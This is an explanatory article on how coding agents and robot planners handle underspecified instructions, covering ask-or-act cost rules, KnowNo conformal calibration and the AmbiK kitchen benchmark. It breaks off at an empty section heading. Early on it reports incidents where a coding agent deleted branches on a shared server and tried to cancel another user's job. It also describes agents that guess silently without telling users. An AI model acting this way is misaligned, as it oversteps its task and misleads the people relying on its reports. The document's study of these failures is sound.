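# Underspecified Instructions for Coding Agents and Robots

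## What is an underspecified instruction, and what can an agent do with one?

An underspecified instruction leaves out information needed to do what the user wants. People often give such instructions to one another, and now also to household robots and coding agents. Coding agents are programs built around a language model that edit files and run commands on a computer. Research on underspecified instructions comes from robotics, linguistics and software engineering, and much of it concerns whether the machine should ask the user a question or go ahead.

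*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a user telling a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The instruction could mean either bowl, but if the robot picks the metal one, it may wreck the microwave or start a fire.

A developer might tell a coding agent to delete "the old branch". A branch is a separate line of work on a shared body of code, and a project may have dozens of them, several of them old. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two similar cases, adapted from the incident log of Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched their names against a pattern and issued a delete command, though the user may have meant only the branches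 on their own machine. In the other, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name on the computing cluster, which could have belonged to somebody else.

### Underspecified and ambiguous

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts gaps by whether the instruction leaves the operation, the object or the scope unstated. "The bowl" leaves the object unstated if there are several bowls. "Clean up old branches" leaves open both which branches count as old and whether to clean up one machine or everybody's.

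An underspecified instruction is ambiguous if it fits two or more distinct actions in the situation at hand, as in both opening cases. An instruction can also be underspecified without suggesting any particular actions to choose between. For example, a manager may tell a programmer to "make the report match the client's format" when the programmer has never seen the format. A third kind of vagueness may be harmless. "Cook something delicious" doesn't specify a dish, but many dishes would satisfy it, so the cook doesn't need to ask anyone.

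*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025), a collection of kitchen tasks for testing robot planners, calls an instruction ambiguous if, given the state of the environment, at least one planning step allows several choices and a wrong choice at that step may have undesirable consequences. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an experiment that withheld details from coding agents, instead defines underspecification as missing information that would prevent an expert from producing a successful solution.

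The two tests for underspecification give different results when a competent person would choose correctly without help. One AmbiK task doesn't say which plate to use for buffalo wings, and any microwave-safe plate will do. The task counts as ambiguous because the kitchen has several plates, but by the expert test nothing is missing, since an expert would take a safe one. Even the choice between the metal and plastic bowls is a doubtful case of underspecification by the expert test, because most adults would take the plastic one unless the food were already in the metal one. The expert test also depends on what the expert may look at. Someone who can read the code doesn't need a fault report to name the faulty file, so Vijayvargiya and colleagues treat file locations as largely redundant information.

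Whether an instruction meets either definition depends on the context as well as the words. "Pick up the cup" is clear in a kitchen with one cup and ambiguous in a kitchen with four. The context includes earlier conversation. If the user has just said "bring me the ceramic cup", then "put the cup on the kitchen table" is clear no matter how many cups there are. Ivanova and colleagues deliberately exclude such history to compare methods fairly, so their tasks include some instructions that a robot in a real household would have understood.

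### How the machines work, and how researchers withhold information

In the robots that Ren and colleagues studied, a language model serves as the planner, which chooses the next step. Because the planner works on text, an object detector turns the camera image into a list of what is on the counter. The software combines that list with the user's instruction and a few examples of plans from other scenes. The model then writes four candidate next steps, such as "put plastic bowl in microwave" and "put metal bowl in microwave", and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a score. Once the system has settled on a step, with or without a person's help, a low-level controller converts the sentence into arm movements. In longer tasks, the cycle repeats with a fresh observation. The planner has no access to anything the object detector leaves out,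 such as what a bowl is made of.

A coding agent runs a similar loop with different tools. The model proposes a shell command, a file edit or a call to an online service. The harness, which is the software around the model, carries out the proposal and returns the result, which the model uses to propose the next action. This repeats until the model ends its turn. Some harness settings require the user to approve every action, some allow low-risk edits without approval, and some run everything without approval. Some harnesses also give the model a tool for asking the user questions, but a model without one can still end its turn with a question.

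To study how a coding agent or robot handles a gap in its instructions, experimenters need to know exactly what is missing, so they usually start with a complete instruction and remove something. Ivanova and colleagues pair "pour it into a ceramic mug" with "pour it into a mug", in a kitchen that has a ceramic mug and a glass one. Vijayvargiya and colleagues started with 500 real fault reports and change requests from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They used the language model GPT-4o to rewrite each one as a summary that conveyed the general problem but was meant to be too vague to solve. GPT-4o also acted as the simulated user, a stand-in for the person who wrote the report. It had the full report, answered the agent's questions only from that, and otherwise replied "I don't have that information". Tests then checked the agent's finished code, and the share of tasks that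 pass is called the resolve rate.

The design allows a clean comparison, since the same task exists with and without its details. It also makes asking look better than it would with real users, because a simulated user replies at once, has the specification to hand and never loses patience. Vijayvargiya and colleagues say they aimed to inject information into the agent's work, without trying to imitate real users, so a gain in resolve rate measures the benefit of the answers but not the burden on a person of giving them.

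### Five possible responses

The agent can ask. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two coding agents working for one person. The first is writing a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone to use for the start and end of each day. The second is writing a checkout page and needs to know whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. If nobody has written the answers down, only the person can supply them.

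Often somebody has written them down, and then the agent can explore. Questions about how a program should behave may have their answers in its tests or in the record of past issues. Searching takes time and may fail, and each failure makes the next attempt less promising, because it raises the odds that the answer was never there. Wang and colleagues put this in a formula. Let r be the chance that the records contain the answer, and f the chance that one search finds it if they do. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

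rf(1 − f)ᵏ / (1 − r + r(1 − f)ᵏ).

With invented values of r = 0.6 and f = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The chance that the next search succeeds falls to 21% after one failure, 14% after two and 8% after three. It may therefore be sensible for an agent to search a couple of times before asking, but it is seldom sensible to search a tenth time. The agent can also search and ask at the same time. In the model of Wang and colleagues, it can submit a question, continue work that does not depend on the answer, keep searching, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

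An agent can also make an assumption and tell the user what it is, for example, "I have taken 'the old branch' to mean the one for last year's login page." The user can then object, but this only helps if they read the message while a mistake can still be corrected.

When an agent guesses silently, it makes an assumption without telling the user, who learns of it from the consequences, if at all. Ji and colleagues found this pattern in the logs of coding agents that had received an unclear target. The agents inferred a plausible object from their environment and acted on it without confirming the choice.

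Last, the agent can stop. It may refuse outright, or return a plan or a trial run that changes nothing. Stopping breaks nothing, but it leaves the work undone, and the user may not know what to add unless the agent says what is missing.

### When a question pays

The choice between asking and acting is older than language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read a user's e-mail and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this help, weighed the benefits and drawbacks of acting, and either did nothing, asked the user or went ahead. When it could not work out the day of a meeting, it displayed the likely week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz recommended "doing less" in this way, but doing it correctly. A coding agent could do the same by listing the old branches before it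 deletes any.

The basic rule takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose the agent's best guess is wrong with probability p, a wrong guess costs L and a question costs c. Acting at once then costs pL on average. Asking costs c and, if the answer settles the matter, nothing more. A question therefore pays when

pL > c,

that is, when the chance of a wrong guess times its cost exceeds the cost of the question. If the user can give a useful answer only some of the time, with probability u, the left side shrinks to upL.

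*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of the choice between asking and acting. The agent estimates how well its best action would do on average, given its current beliefs. For each candidate question, it then estimates how well the best action would do after each possible answer, and averages these results, weighted by how likely each answer is. The value of the information is this average minus the first estimate. The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, and acts if no question's value exceeds that burden. A question therefore has no value if every answer would lead to the same action, however unsure the agent is. For example, a robot with two identical clean mugs in front of it has no reason to ask which one to use.

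An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on L. A coding agent has chosen a branch and has a 20% chance of being wrong. Answering a question takes the user two minutes, including the interruption.

Suppose the user wants to archive the branch, and anyone can restore it. A mistake takes three minutes to notice and undo, so the expected loss from guessing is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 minutes. That is less than the two minutes a question takes, so the agent should go ahead and report which branch it archived. If the user instead wants to delete the branch from the server, which holds the only copy, a mistake destroys a day's work, or 480 minutes. The expected loss is then 0.2 × 480 = 96 minutes, and the agent should ask. Dividing c by L gives the chance of error at which asking and guessing have the same expected loss. This is two thirds for the archive and about 0.4% for the deletion, so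 an agent that is 99% sure which branch to delete should still ask.

An agent risks little by archiving because the user can correct the mistake afterward. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) accounts for such corrections by including what the agent would learn from them in an action's value. A final action has no such added value. In a question-answering test where users could correct a wrong answer, the method often estimated no benefit from asking first. This reasoning holds only if the user notices the error, which is another reason for an agent to state its assumption rather than guess silently.

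The rule is hard to apply because the agent has to estimate p and L itself. Language models can be confident and wrong, as Ren and colleagues stress, so the agent may greatly underestimate p. It can also misjudge L, which depends on the action's blast radius, meaning how far its effects spread and how hard they are to undo. For example, Anthropic lists mistaking a shared resource for a test resource among the causes of dangerous actions by agents.

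The value of c also varies. Wang and colleagues distinguish the interruption to the person, the time the person spends answering, and the delay while the task waits. An agent with other work to do can do better by asking early, since the answer may arrive before it is needed. When one person oversees several agents, each question also delays the other agents, and Wang and colleagues show that no policy based on each task in isolation is optimal.

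### What people do

Human conversation offers a rough comparison. Clarification requests make up about 4% of turns in spontaneous conversation and 11% in strict instruction-following, according to *Taking Action Towards Graceful Interaction* (Madureira and Schlangen, 2024). Ivanova and colleagues cite these figures to argue that robots have a particular need to detect ambiguity.

The two numbers measure different things. The 4% comes from *On the Means for Clarification in Dialogue* (Purver, Ginzburg and Healey, 2001), which examined about 150,000 words of British dialogue. Requests for clarification made up just under 4% of sentences in everyday talk. More than a quarter of the requests were stock phrases such as "Pardon?" and "Eh?", and about 35% were questions about which words the speaker had said. Many of the requests therefore repaired a mishearing, which doesn't happen with typed instructions.

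The 11% comes from a game in which one player describes a clip-art scene and another, the drawer, rebuilds it without seeing it. In *Instruction Clarification Requests in Multimodal Collaborative Dialogue Games*, Madureira and Schlangen (2023) found that 8,807 of the drawers' messages, or 11.36%, asked for more information about an instruction. About 59% of the games contained no such request, and in the rest, requests made up 24% of the drawers' messages. *A recipe for annotating grounded clarifications* (2021) found that 6.5% of turns in another collection of instruction-giving dialogues were clarification requests. These rates vary too much to give a robot a target. People may still follow something like the cost rule. The 2021 paper lists irreversible actions, which call for more certainty, among the possible reasons that so many of the requests in its collection concerned the task itself.

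Speakers leave things out for good reasons. The philosopher Paul Grice held that people talking for a shared purpose follow a Cooperative Principle, each contributing what that purpose requires. He divided the principle into maxims of quantity, quality, relation and manner, under which a speaker should be suitably informative, truthful, relevant and clear (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Paul Grice*, 2005). Under the maxim of quantity, a speaker should say as much as the listener needs, and no more. Madureira and Schlangen's study of the drawing game adds that a speaker may fairly leave an instruction incomplete if spelling it out would take more effort than answering a question about it.

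A listener can draw conclusions from what a speaker omits. Ivanova and colleagues do not expect a robot to ask whether to wash the vegetables before making a salad, because everyone understands that it should. A person who wants them unwashed has to say so. But no convention favours a ceramic mug over a glass one for serving coffee, so if the user cares which it is, the robot has to ask.

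## How can a robot planner work out when to ask for help?

The cost rule needs an estimate of how likely the robot's best guess is to be wrong, and a language model's own estimate may be far too low. In 2023, Ren and colleagues at Princeton University and Google DeepMind addressed this with a method called KnowNo ("Know When You Don't Know"). The user chooses an acceptable failure rate, say 15%. The developers run the model on a few hundred practice scenes with known answers and use the confidence it gave each right answer to set a threshold. If certain assumptions hold, the robot then completes at least 85% of its tasks, however unreliable the model's confidence is. Several later methods build on KnowNo or use it as a baseline.

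### From an instruction to a letter

KnowNo turns the choice of the next step into a multiple-choice question. In one scene, a robot is in an office kitchen with two closed drawers, a top one and a middle one. A Coke, a bottled tea and a Pepsi are on the counter, and the user says, "Put the Coke in the drawer please." The examples in the prompt lead the model to write four options that differ in meaning, not just in wording. Here they included putting the Coke in the top drawer, putting it in the bottom drawer and picking up the Pepsi. The software shuffles these together with a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The kitchen has no bottom drawer, and none of the model's options mentions the middle one. If the user wants the middle drawer, the fifth option is therefore the right answer, and the user can then tell the robot what to do.

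Next, the software gives the model the lettered list and asks for one letter. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), so the software can read the probability of each of the five letters. Conformal prediction then discards the unlikely options. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the robot asks the user to choose among them. The software can rephrase the list as an ordinary question, such as "Do you like peanut butter or not?"

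Scoring single letters avoids two problems with scoring whole sentences such as "put the Coke in the top drawer". A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a long sentence scores lower than a short one that makes just as much sense. The model also splits its probability between paraphrases, such as "open the top drawer and put the sponge in it" and "put the sponge in the top drawer by first opening it". With single letters, every option has the same length, and the model has already written options with distinct meanings.

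Ren and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on simulated tabletop tasks, with a 15% target failure rate for both. When the instruction was vague about number, as in "put some blocks in the green bowl", the robot asked for help in 79% of trials with letter scores and in every trial with sentence probabilities. When only a name was vague, such as "receptacle" for a bowl, it asked in 18% and 32% of trials, respectively. Correcting the sentence probabilities for length did not help, so the multiple-choice format may also make the model's confidence more accurate.

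Letters have drawbacks too. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which the team also tried, favoured options D and E over A and B regardless of content. The method also needs access to the model's probabilities, and *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) notes that current proprietary models often do not expose them. A developer can instead run the model many times and count its answers. Ren and colleagues tried this with 20 differently worded prompts per scene. It took 20 times the computation, and in some scenes none of the 20 runs chose the right option, which therefore got a score of zero.

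### Setting the threshold

Conformal prediction is a general statistical method that long predates its use with language models. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes it as a way to turn any rough measure of uncertainty, from any model, into a rigorous one. It requires a calibration set of N cases with known answers, drawn from the same source as future cases. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenes, and a person labelled the right option in each.

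Every calibration scene gets a score:

score = 1 − (the model's confidence in the right option).

A high score means that the model gave the right option little credit. The user then chooses a failure rate ε, and the software sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at the quantile

⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ / N,

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q. In a new scene, the software keeps every option in which the model has a confidence of at least 1 − q. The options it keeps form the prediction set.

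With N = 400 and ε = 0.15, 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, which rounds up to 341, so q is the 341st smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.80 (this number and the confidences that follow are invented). Then the model gave the right option a confidence of at least 0.20 in 341 of the 400 scenes, and the robot will keep any option with a confidence of at least 0.20.

Now the user asks the robot to put the bowl in the microwave. The model gives the plastic bowl 0.52, the metal bowl 0.33, and the other three options 0.05 each. Two options pass the threshold, so the robot asks which bowl the user means. Later the user asks for an apple, and the counter holds an apple, a Pepsi and a sponge. The model gives "pick up the apple" 0.88 and no other option more than 0.06. Only one option passes, so the robot fetches the apple. The robot asked about the bowls because the metal bowl also passed the threshold, not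 because 0.52 is low. If the remaining 0.48 had been spread evenly over the other four options, each would have had 0.12, and the robot would have picked up the plastic bowl without asking.

This works because, if the new scene comes from the same source as the 400 calibration scenes, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls in the lowest 341 places is therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85%. Whenever it does, the prediction set contains the right option, and this argument holds even if the model is inaccurate.

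If the prediction set contains only the right option, the robot carries it out. If the set contains the right option among others, the robot asks and the user picks it. If the right option is missing, the robot may do the wrong thing, or it may show the user a list without the right answer, in which case the user stops the robot. The 15% allowance therefore covers halted tasks as well as wrong actions.

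The 85% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new scenes. A developer calibrates once and keeps the threshold, and an unlucky draw of 400 scenes will make it too lenient. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of the true success rate for a fixed calibration set, which for 400 scenes and a target of 85% lies mostly between about 81% and 89%. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate to a stricter failure rate, chosen so that the robot meets the user's target with 99% probability. Here the stricter rate is about 11%, and q becomes the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st. This lowers the confidence an option needs to stay in the set, so more options qualify and the robot asks more often.

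The 2026 paper *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* applies the same quantile to a vision-language model, which processes images as well as text. The model checks a robot's candidate actions before the robot carries one out.

### Tasks with several steps

A robot that clears a table has to choose correctly several times in a row. If it had an 85% chance of keeping the right option at each of three steps, and the steps were independent, it would keep the right option at all three only 61% of the time. But the steps are not independent, because what the robot does at one step changes what it sees at the next. This breaks the assumption that every new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that an agent whose confidence is accurate at each step may still have inaccurate confidence about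 the whole task.

KnowNo handles this by calibrating on whole tasks. Each calibration case is a complete sequence of correct steps, and the sequence's confidence is the model's lowest confidence in the right option at any step. If the model gave the right options 0.90, 0.35 and 0.70, the sequence's confidence is 0.35 and its score is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. The software finds q from these scores as before.

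The robot can apply the same threshold at each step without knowing which step will have the lowest confidence, because the lowest confidence passes the threshold exactly when every step's confidence does. Calibrating only on sequences of correct actions is enough, because the robot, with help where necessary, stays on a correct path as long as the prediction set contains the right option. The first time the set misses the right option, the task already counts as a failure.

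Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, measured what goes wrong without this precaution. They used four programs that follow written directions through photographed buildings, choosing where to move at each point. When they treated every step as a separate calibration case and aimed to keep the right move in the set 90% of the time, the sets contained it at only 85% to 89% of steps on the standard routes. With a target of 70%, they got 61% to 65%. Some of this shortfall may be due to differences between the test buildings and the calibration buildings. Taking one score per route, from its worst step, and adjusting it for the program's confidence brought every figure above its target but made the sets larger. For one program with a 90% target, the average set grew from 2.6 moves to 6.7, which is a lot for a robot to ask a user to choose from.

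### What happened in the tests

Ren and colleagues first tested KnowNo on a simulated arm that moved blocks and bowls around a table. The instructions were vague about names, numbers or positions. For example, a user might say "put the yellow block next to the green bowl" but want it on a particular side. Across 200 trials for each kind of vagueness, KnowNo came closest overall to the target success rate of 85%. A rival method, which prompted the model to list the options that might be right, had a success rate of only 35% on the instructions about position.

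The most informative comparison is between KnowNo and a simpler rule that uses the same letter probabilities. The simpler rule adds options, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level. This would be sensible if the model's confidence were accurate. On the real robots, the team tuned this rule to give the same share of correct plans as KnowNo, so that they could compare how often the robot asked for help under each method.

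In the toy-food test, a robot arm sorted three items onto two plates to suit a simulated person who liked healthy food. The prompt revealed only some of the person's preferences, so the model had to generalise or ask about the rest. The target success rate was 75%. In the kitchen test, a mobile robot fetched things from a counter, put them in drawers or threw them away, with a target of 85%. Both tests used Google's PaLM-2L model.

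| Test | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy-food sorting | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Toy-food sorting | Simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Toy-food sorting | No help | 41% | 38% | 0 |
| Office kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Office kitchen | Simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Office kitchen | No help | 62% | 51% | 0 |

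Help raised the share of completed sorting tasks from 38% to 74%, and KnowNo needed less of it than the simpler rule. But the robot still asked at least one question in 92% of the sorting trials, which is about what one would expect with three items and a 58% chance of a question at each. A person who has to answer questions nearly every time may prefer to sort the food themselves.

The robot asked for help in 67% of the kitchen tasks, and in at least roughly a quarter of all the tasks the question was needless. The instructions were split evenly among seven types, four of which gave the robot no reason to ask. Two of the four were clear, such as "bring me a Coke". In the other two, any of several objects would do, as when the user asked for a cola and either Coke or Pepsi was acceptable. A robot that asked only when it needed to would therefore have asked in at most about 43% of tasks.

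A high help rate is sometimes appropriate. In another test, which used a robot with two arms, every instruction was ambiguous, usually about which arm to use. The robot asked for help in 92% of cases and planned correctly in 84%.

### An average over similar scenes

An 85% guarantee means that the robot will succeed with at least 85% of requests overall, though users may take it to mean that the robot has an 85% chance of handling their next request correctly. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population split into two groups, one with 90% of the people and the other with 10%. A method that is always right about the larger group and always wrong about the smaller one achieves 90% coverage. Similarly, if 85% of a household's requests were clear and 15% were ambiguous, a robot could meet its target by handling every clear request correctly and guessing wrong, without asking for help,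 on every ambiguous one.

In the kitchen, with a Coke and a Sprite on the counter, the user said "put the soda in the drawer". Either soda could have gone in either of two drawers, so the request had four possible readings. KnowNo kept only one, the Coke in the top drawer, so the robot didn't ask for help. That reading happened to be what the user wanted. Ren and colleagues attribute the result to the model's bias towards top drawers. If the user had wanted the middle drawer, the robot would still have chosen the top one without asking.

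A robot could keep the stronger promise for every individual request only by always asking for help. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, a 2026 robotics paper, cites a proof that a finite calibration set can't guarantee coverage for each particular input unless the method returns every possible answer. The paper also warns that the standard method's coverage can fall far short in situations that are rare in the calibration set.

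A middle option, which Angelopoulos and Bates explain, is to calibrate separately for each type of request. The guarantee then holds within each type, but each type needs its own labelled scenes, and strict targets need many. To promise 99% success on requests that involve a stove, a developer needs at least 99 labelled stove scenes, because with 98 the formula uses the 99th smallest score, which doesn't exist. With the stricter correction for reusing a calibration set, the minimum rises to 459. Labelling 400 scenes took the KnowNo team an hour and a half for single-step tasks and about four hours for multi-step ones.

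The guarantee also no longer holds if the robot moves somewhere unlike its calibration scenes. Feliren and colleagues found that when calibration and test routes came from the same pool, the share of routes with the right move in the set at every step was within 0.2 percentage points of the target. In new buildings, that share fell below the target in all but one of the combinations of program and route collection they reported. Ren and colleagues imagine a robot collecting its calibration scenes in the user's own home, which would help until the household's habits changed.

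### Eyes, hands and honest answers

KnowNo's guarantee covers only whether the plan is correct, so a task can still fail if another part of the robot fails. The kitchen robot's plans were correct 87% of the time, above the target of 85%, but it finished only 76% of its tasks because its arm carried out a chosen step successfully only about 86% of the time. The gap between correct plans and finished tasks was much smaller for the toy-food robot, whose arm failed only once in 50 trials.

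The planner also can't detect errors in the object detector's list. In the sorting test, the detector often confused dark items such as peanut butter and a meat patty, so the researchers avoided putting such items on the table together. That was reasonable in a test of planning, but nobody will keep them apart in a real kitchen. If the detector labels a metal bowl as plastic, the model may be very confident in the wrong option, and then the robot won't ask for help.

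The guarantee also assumes that the user answers truthfully and picks the right option. People can mishear, change their minds or press the wrong button, and any such mistakes add to the failure rate that the user chose.

Developers can account for some of these failures in the calibration. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets the threshold for asking by running complete tasks and recording whether they succeed, so a dropped cup counts as a failure just as a bad plan does. This gives users a figure closer to the one they care about, but each calibration case requires a full run of the robot instead of a label.

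### Errors of unequal cost

KnowNo weights all failures equally. Putting a block on the wrong side of a bowl counts as much toward the 15% failure allowance as putting a metal bowl in a microwave. Lowering ε makes the robot more careful about both, so a user who wants to protect the microwave also has to answer more questions about blocks.

The cost rule would treat the two cases differently. For robots, Derner assigns a cost to each combination of instruction and response: 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 5 for carrying out an ambiguous one, and 1 for asking a needless question. With these costs, a robot should ask about an instruction when the probability that it is ambiguous exceeds one in six, and should not act on it when the probability that it is unsafe exceeds one in 19. These costs are preferences, not measurements, and another operator might choose others. But almost any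 sensible choice will require different thresholds for different dangers, and KnowNo uses a single threshold for all of them.

Conformal methods can be adapted to count only the errors that matter. *CORA*, a 2026 paper on agents that operate phones, calibrates a bound on how often the agent carries out a harmful action on its own. Someone must first label which actions in the calibration set are harmful, and the bound again holds only on average.

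A limit on the average error rate may be the wrong kind of protection against the worst errors. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, distinguish keeping the risk of an error within a bound from preventing the error, which requires an independently verified mechanism. In the kitchen, this could be a sensor that stops the microwave from starting if there is metal inside. A robot with such a sensor could use a larger ε for everything else.

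### Asking only when the answer changes the action

KnowNo lets the user choose the failure rate but not the help rate that results. Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, tried to control both rates. Their robot works out the best action for each thing the person might want, which they call an intent. It adds up the confidences of intents that lead to the same action, and asks for help only if more than one action remains.

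A question has no value if every answer would lead to the same action. Suppose a person has begun sorting things into three bins and the robot is holding a carrot. If "vegetables" and "produce" are both plausible rules for one bin, the carrot goes there either way, so the robot puts it there without asking. If "orange things" is also a plausible rule for another bin, the carrot could belong in either bin, so the robot asks.

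Lidard and colleagues also calibrate differently. They try many combinations of the confidence threshold and the model's temperature, a setting that makes its confidences more or less extreme. They test each combination on 400 scenes and keep it only if they can statistically rule out a rate of wrong actions above the user's limit. They can limit the help rate in the same way. Sometimes no combination survives because the model can't meet both limits, and the user has to relax one of them. In tasks with several steps, the guarantee about help is weaker, because after a wrong action the robot is in a situation that the calibration didn't cover. The limit on help then has to include the failure rate as well.

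In a simulated test, a robot car and a human-driven car had to cross a room through five narrow hallways without meeting in one. The robot asked for help in 27% of runs, compared with 58% for KnowNo, and the two methods succeeded about equally often (86% and 87%). The difference was smaller on real robot arms. The robot asked for help at some point in 87% of tasks when sorting household objects into bins, compared with 98% for KnowNo, and in 85% of tasks in a test with two arms, compared with 93%.

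A fourth result is hard to interpret. A simulated robot that followed a person around a house reportedly succeeded in 86% of runs while asking for help in 0%, but the same robot succeeded in only 61% with help switched off. If it really never asked, the extra successes are unexplained, and the result should carry little weight.

The method could weigh errors by severity, since it accepts any measure of loss between 0 and 1, but the experiments counted every wrong action equally. The guarantee holds only if the arm carries out its instructions, and if the person has an intent from a fixed list and can put it into words.

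### Weak models ask more

The guarantee holds for any model, but a planner with a poor model has to ask for help more often to meet it. Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM-2L with GPT-3.5 in the kitchen tasks, without running the physical robot. Despite its bias towards certain letters, GPT-3.5 reached the same 87% rate of correct plans, but it needed help in 86% of tasks, compared with 67% for PaLM-2L.

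Lidard and colleagues saw the same pattern in the hallways with three predictors of increasing quality. Without help, the robot succeeded in 59% of runs with the weakest predictor, 68% with the next and 100% with the best. When it could ask for help, it succeeded in 86% of runs with the weakest predictor and asked in 27%. With the next, it succeeded in 87% and asked in only 4%. With the best, it never asked. The help rates from 2023 are therefore a poor guide to what a current planner would need, and a better model should ask less under the same guarantee. Developers can also train a model to need less help. *CoFineLLM*, a 2025 paper, reports smaller prediction sets and less need for help after such training.

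Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the model's confidence is pure noise, the sets contain a random selection of answers, large enough to include the right one at the target rate. A robot with such a model would ask for help constantly and still meet its target. Meeting the target therefore doesn't show that a robot can recognise an ambiguous instruction. A low help rate doesn't show it either, since the robot may be asking about the wrong things. To test whether a robot can recognise ambiguity, researchers need instructions that they have already marked as ambiguous or clear, such as the paired kitchen tasks of Ivanova and colleagues.

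## Can robot planners tell ambiguous household tasks from clear ones?

Ivanova and colleagues tested robot planners on AmbiK, their collection of paired kitchen tasks, and found that the planners mostly could not tell ambiguous tasks from clear ones. Many never asked for help, and the others asked about as often when a task was clear as when it was ambiguous. Those planners ran on language models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models did much better in a 2026 smart-home test, though some asked too often and others too rarely.

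### A thousand pairs of kitchen tasks

AmbiK pairs 1,000 ambiguous tasks with clear ones and sorts the pairs by what the robot would need to know to resolve the ambiguity.

In 42% of the pairs, the missing detail is a matter of preference, such as whether the coffee goes into the ceramic mug or the glass one. Only the user knows, so the robot should always ask. In another 42.5%, common sense is enough. A robot told to "crack two eggs into the blender", in a kitchen with chicken eggs and goose eggs, should normally take the chicken eggs without asking. The remaining 15.5% depend on knowledge of kitchen safety, such as which plates can go in a microwave. Again, the robot should usually know the answer, but Ivanova and colleagues are more tolerant of a question with an obvious answer here, because a wrong choice is more dangerous.

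To build the kitchens, the team listed more than 750 foods and utensils and grouped similar ones together, such as different kinds of yoghurt. Each kitchen got at least three items from each of several random groups, so in most kitchens a vague instruction could refer to more than one item. The language model Mistral wrote a clear task for each kitchen. ChatGPT then rewrote the task in three ambiguous ways, one for each type of ambiguity, and added a question and answer to resolve the ambiguity. Three team members chose the best version and corrected it, and they agreed more than 95% of the time.

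Good safety examples were hard to find, so labellers were instructed to choose the safety version whenever it sounded adequate, and to choose common sense over preferences. The shares of the three types therefore don't reflect how often each comes up in a real home.

Half of all AmbiK tasks are clear, and only 42% of the ambiguous ones call for a question, so a robot that never asked would be right not to ask in 79% of tasks.

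### The methods and the measures

Ivanova and colleagues tested three methods based on conformal prediction and two simpler ones. One of the conformal methods, KnowNo, asks for help when more than one option gets enough confidence.

The second, *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment* (Mullen and Manocha, 2024), multiplies the model's confidence in each option by a score for whether the action is feasible. One version of the score is 1 if every object in the option is in the scene and 0 otherwise, which rules out options containing objects that the model made up. Another version is the probability that the model answers "True" when asked whether the action is possible and safe.

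In the earlier example, the model gave the plastic bowl a confidence of 0.52 and the metal bowl 0.33. If their feasibility scores are 0.95 and 0.05 (also invented), the products are 0.49 and 0.02. Any threshold between those products leaves only the plastic bowl, so the robot doesn't ask for help. In a real-world test with tasks from the KnowNo data, LAP reduced the help rate by more than a third compared with earlier methods at a success rate of 70%.

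The third method, LofreeCP, doesn't need the model's probabilities. Su, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *API Is Enough*, designed it for question answering. The software puts the same question to the model about 30 times and counts how often each answer comes up. It would take 9,604 runs to estimate a probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, but conformal prediction only needs to rank the answers. Many answers tie on the count, so the method adds two corrections:

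score = −F + λ₁H − λ₂S.

Here F is the answer's share of the runs, H measures how spread out the answers to that question are, and S is the answer's similarity in meaning to the most common one. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are tunable, and answers with low scores stay in the prediction set. On trivia questions with a 25% error target, LofreeCP's sets averaged 1.43 answers, compared with 1.59 for the standard method, which had full access to the probabilities. Ivanova and colleagues were the first to apply LofreeCP to robot tasks, and they fixed both weights at 0.1 instead of tuning them.

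In the two simpler methods, the model writes a single action. With the plain prompt, it then labels that action "Certain" or "Uncertain", following a few worked examples. In the no-help condition, the robot always carries out the action.

Besides the help rate, the team used four measures:

- The correct help rate is the share of tasks in which the robot made the right decision about asking, where "right" means asking about preferences and nothing else.
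- Intent coverage is the share of keywords for the intended action, such as "glass", that appear in the robot's options.
- Set overlap compares the robot's options with the true ones, such as the glass mug and the ceramic mug. It is the number of options in both sets divided by the number in either, and applies only to preferences about objects.
- Pair differentiation is the share of pairs in which the prediction set is larger for the ambiguous task than for its clear twin. With the plain prompt, the model must label the ambiguous task uncertain and the clear one certain.

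### What the planners did

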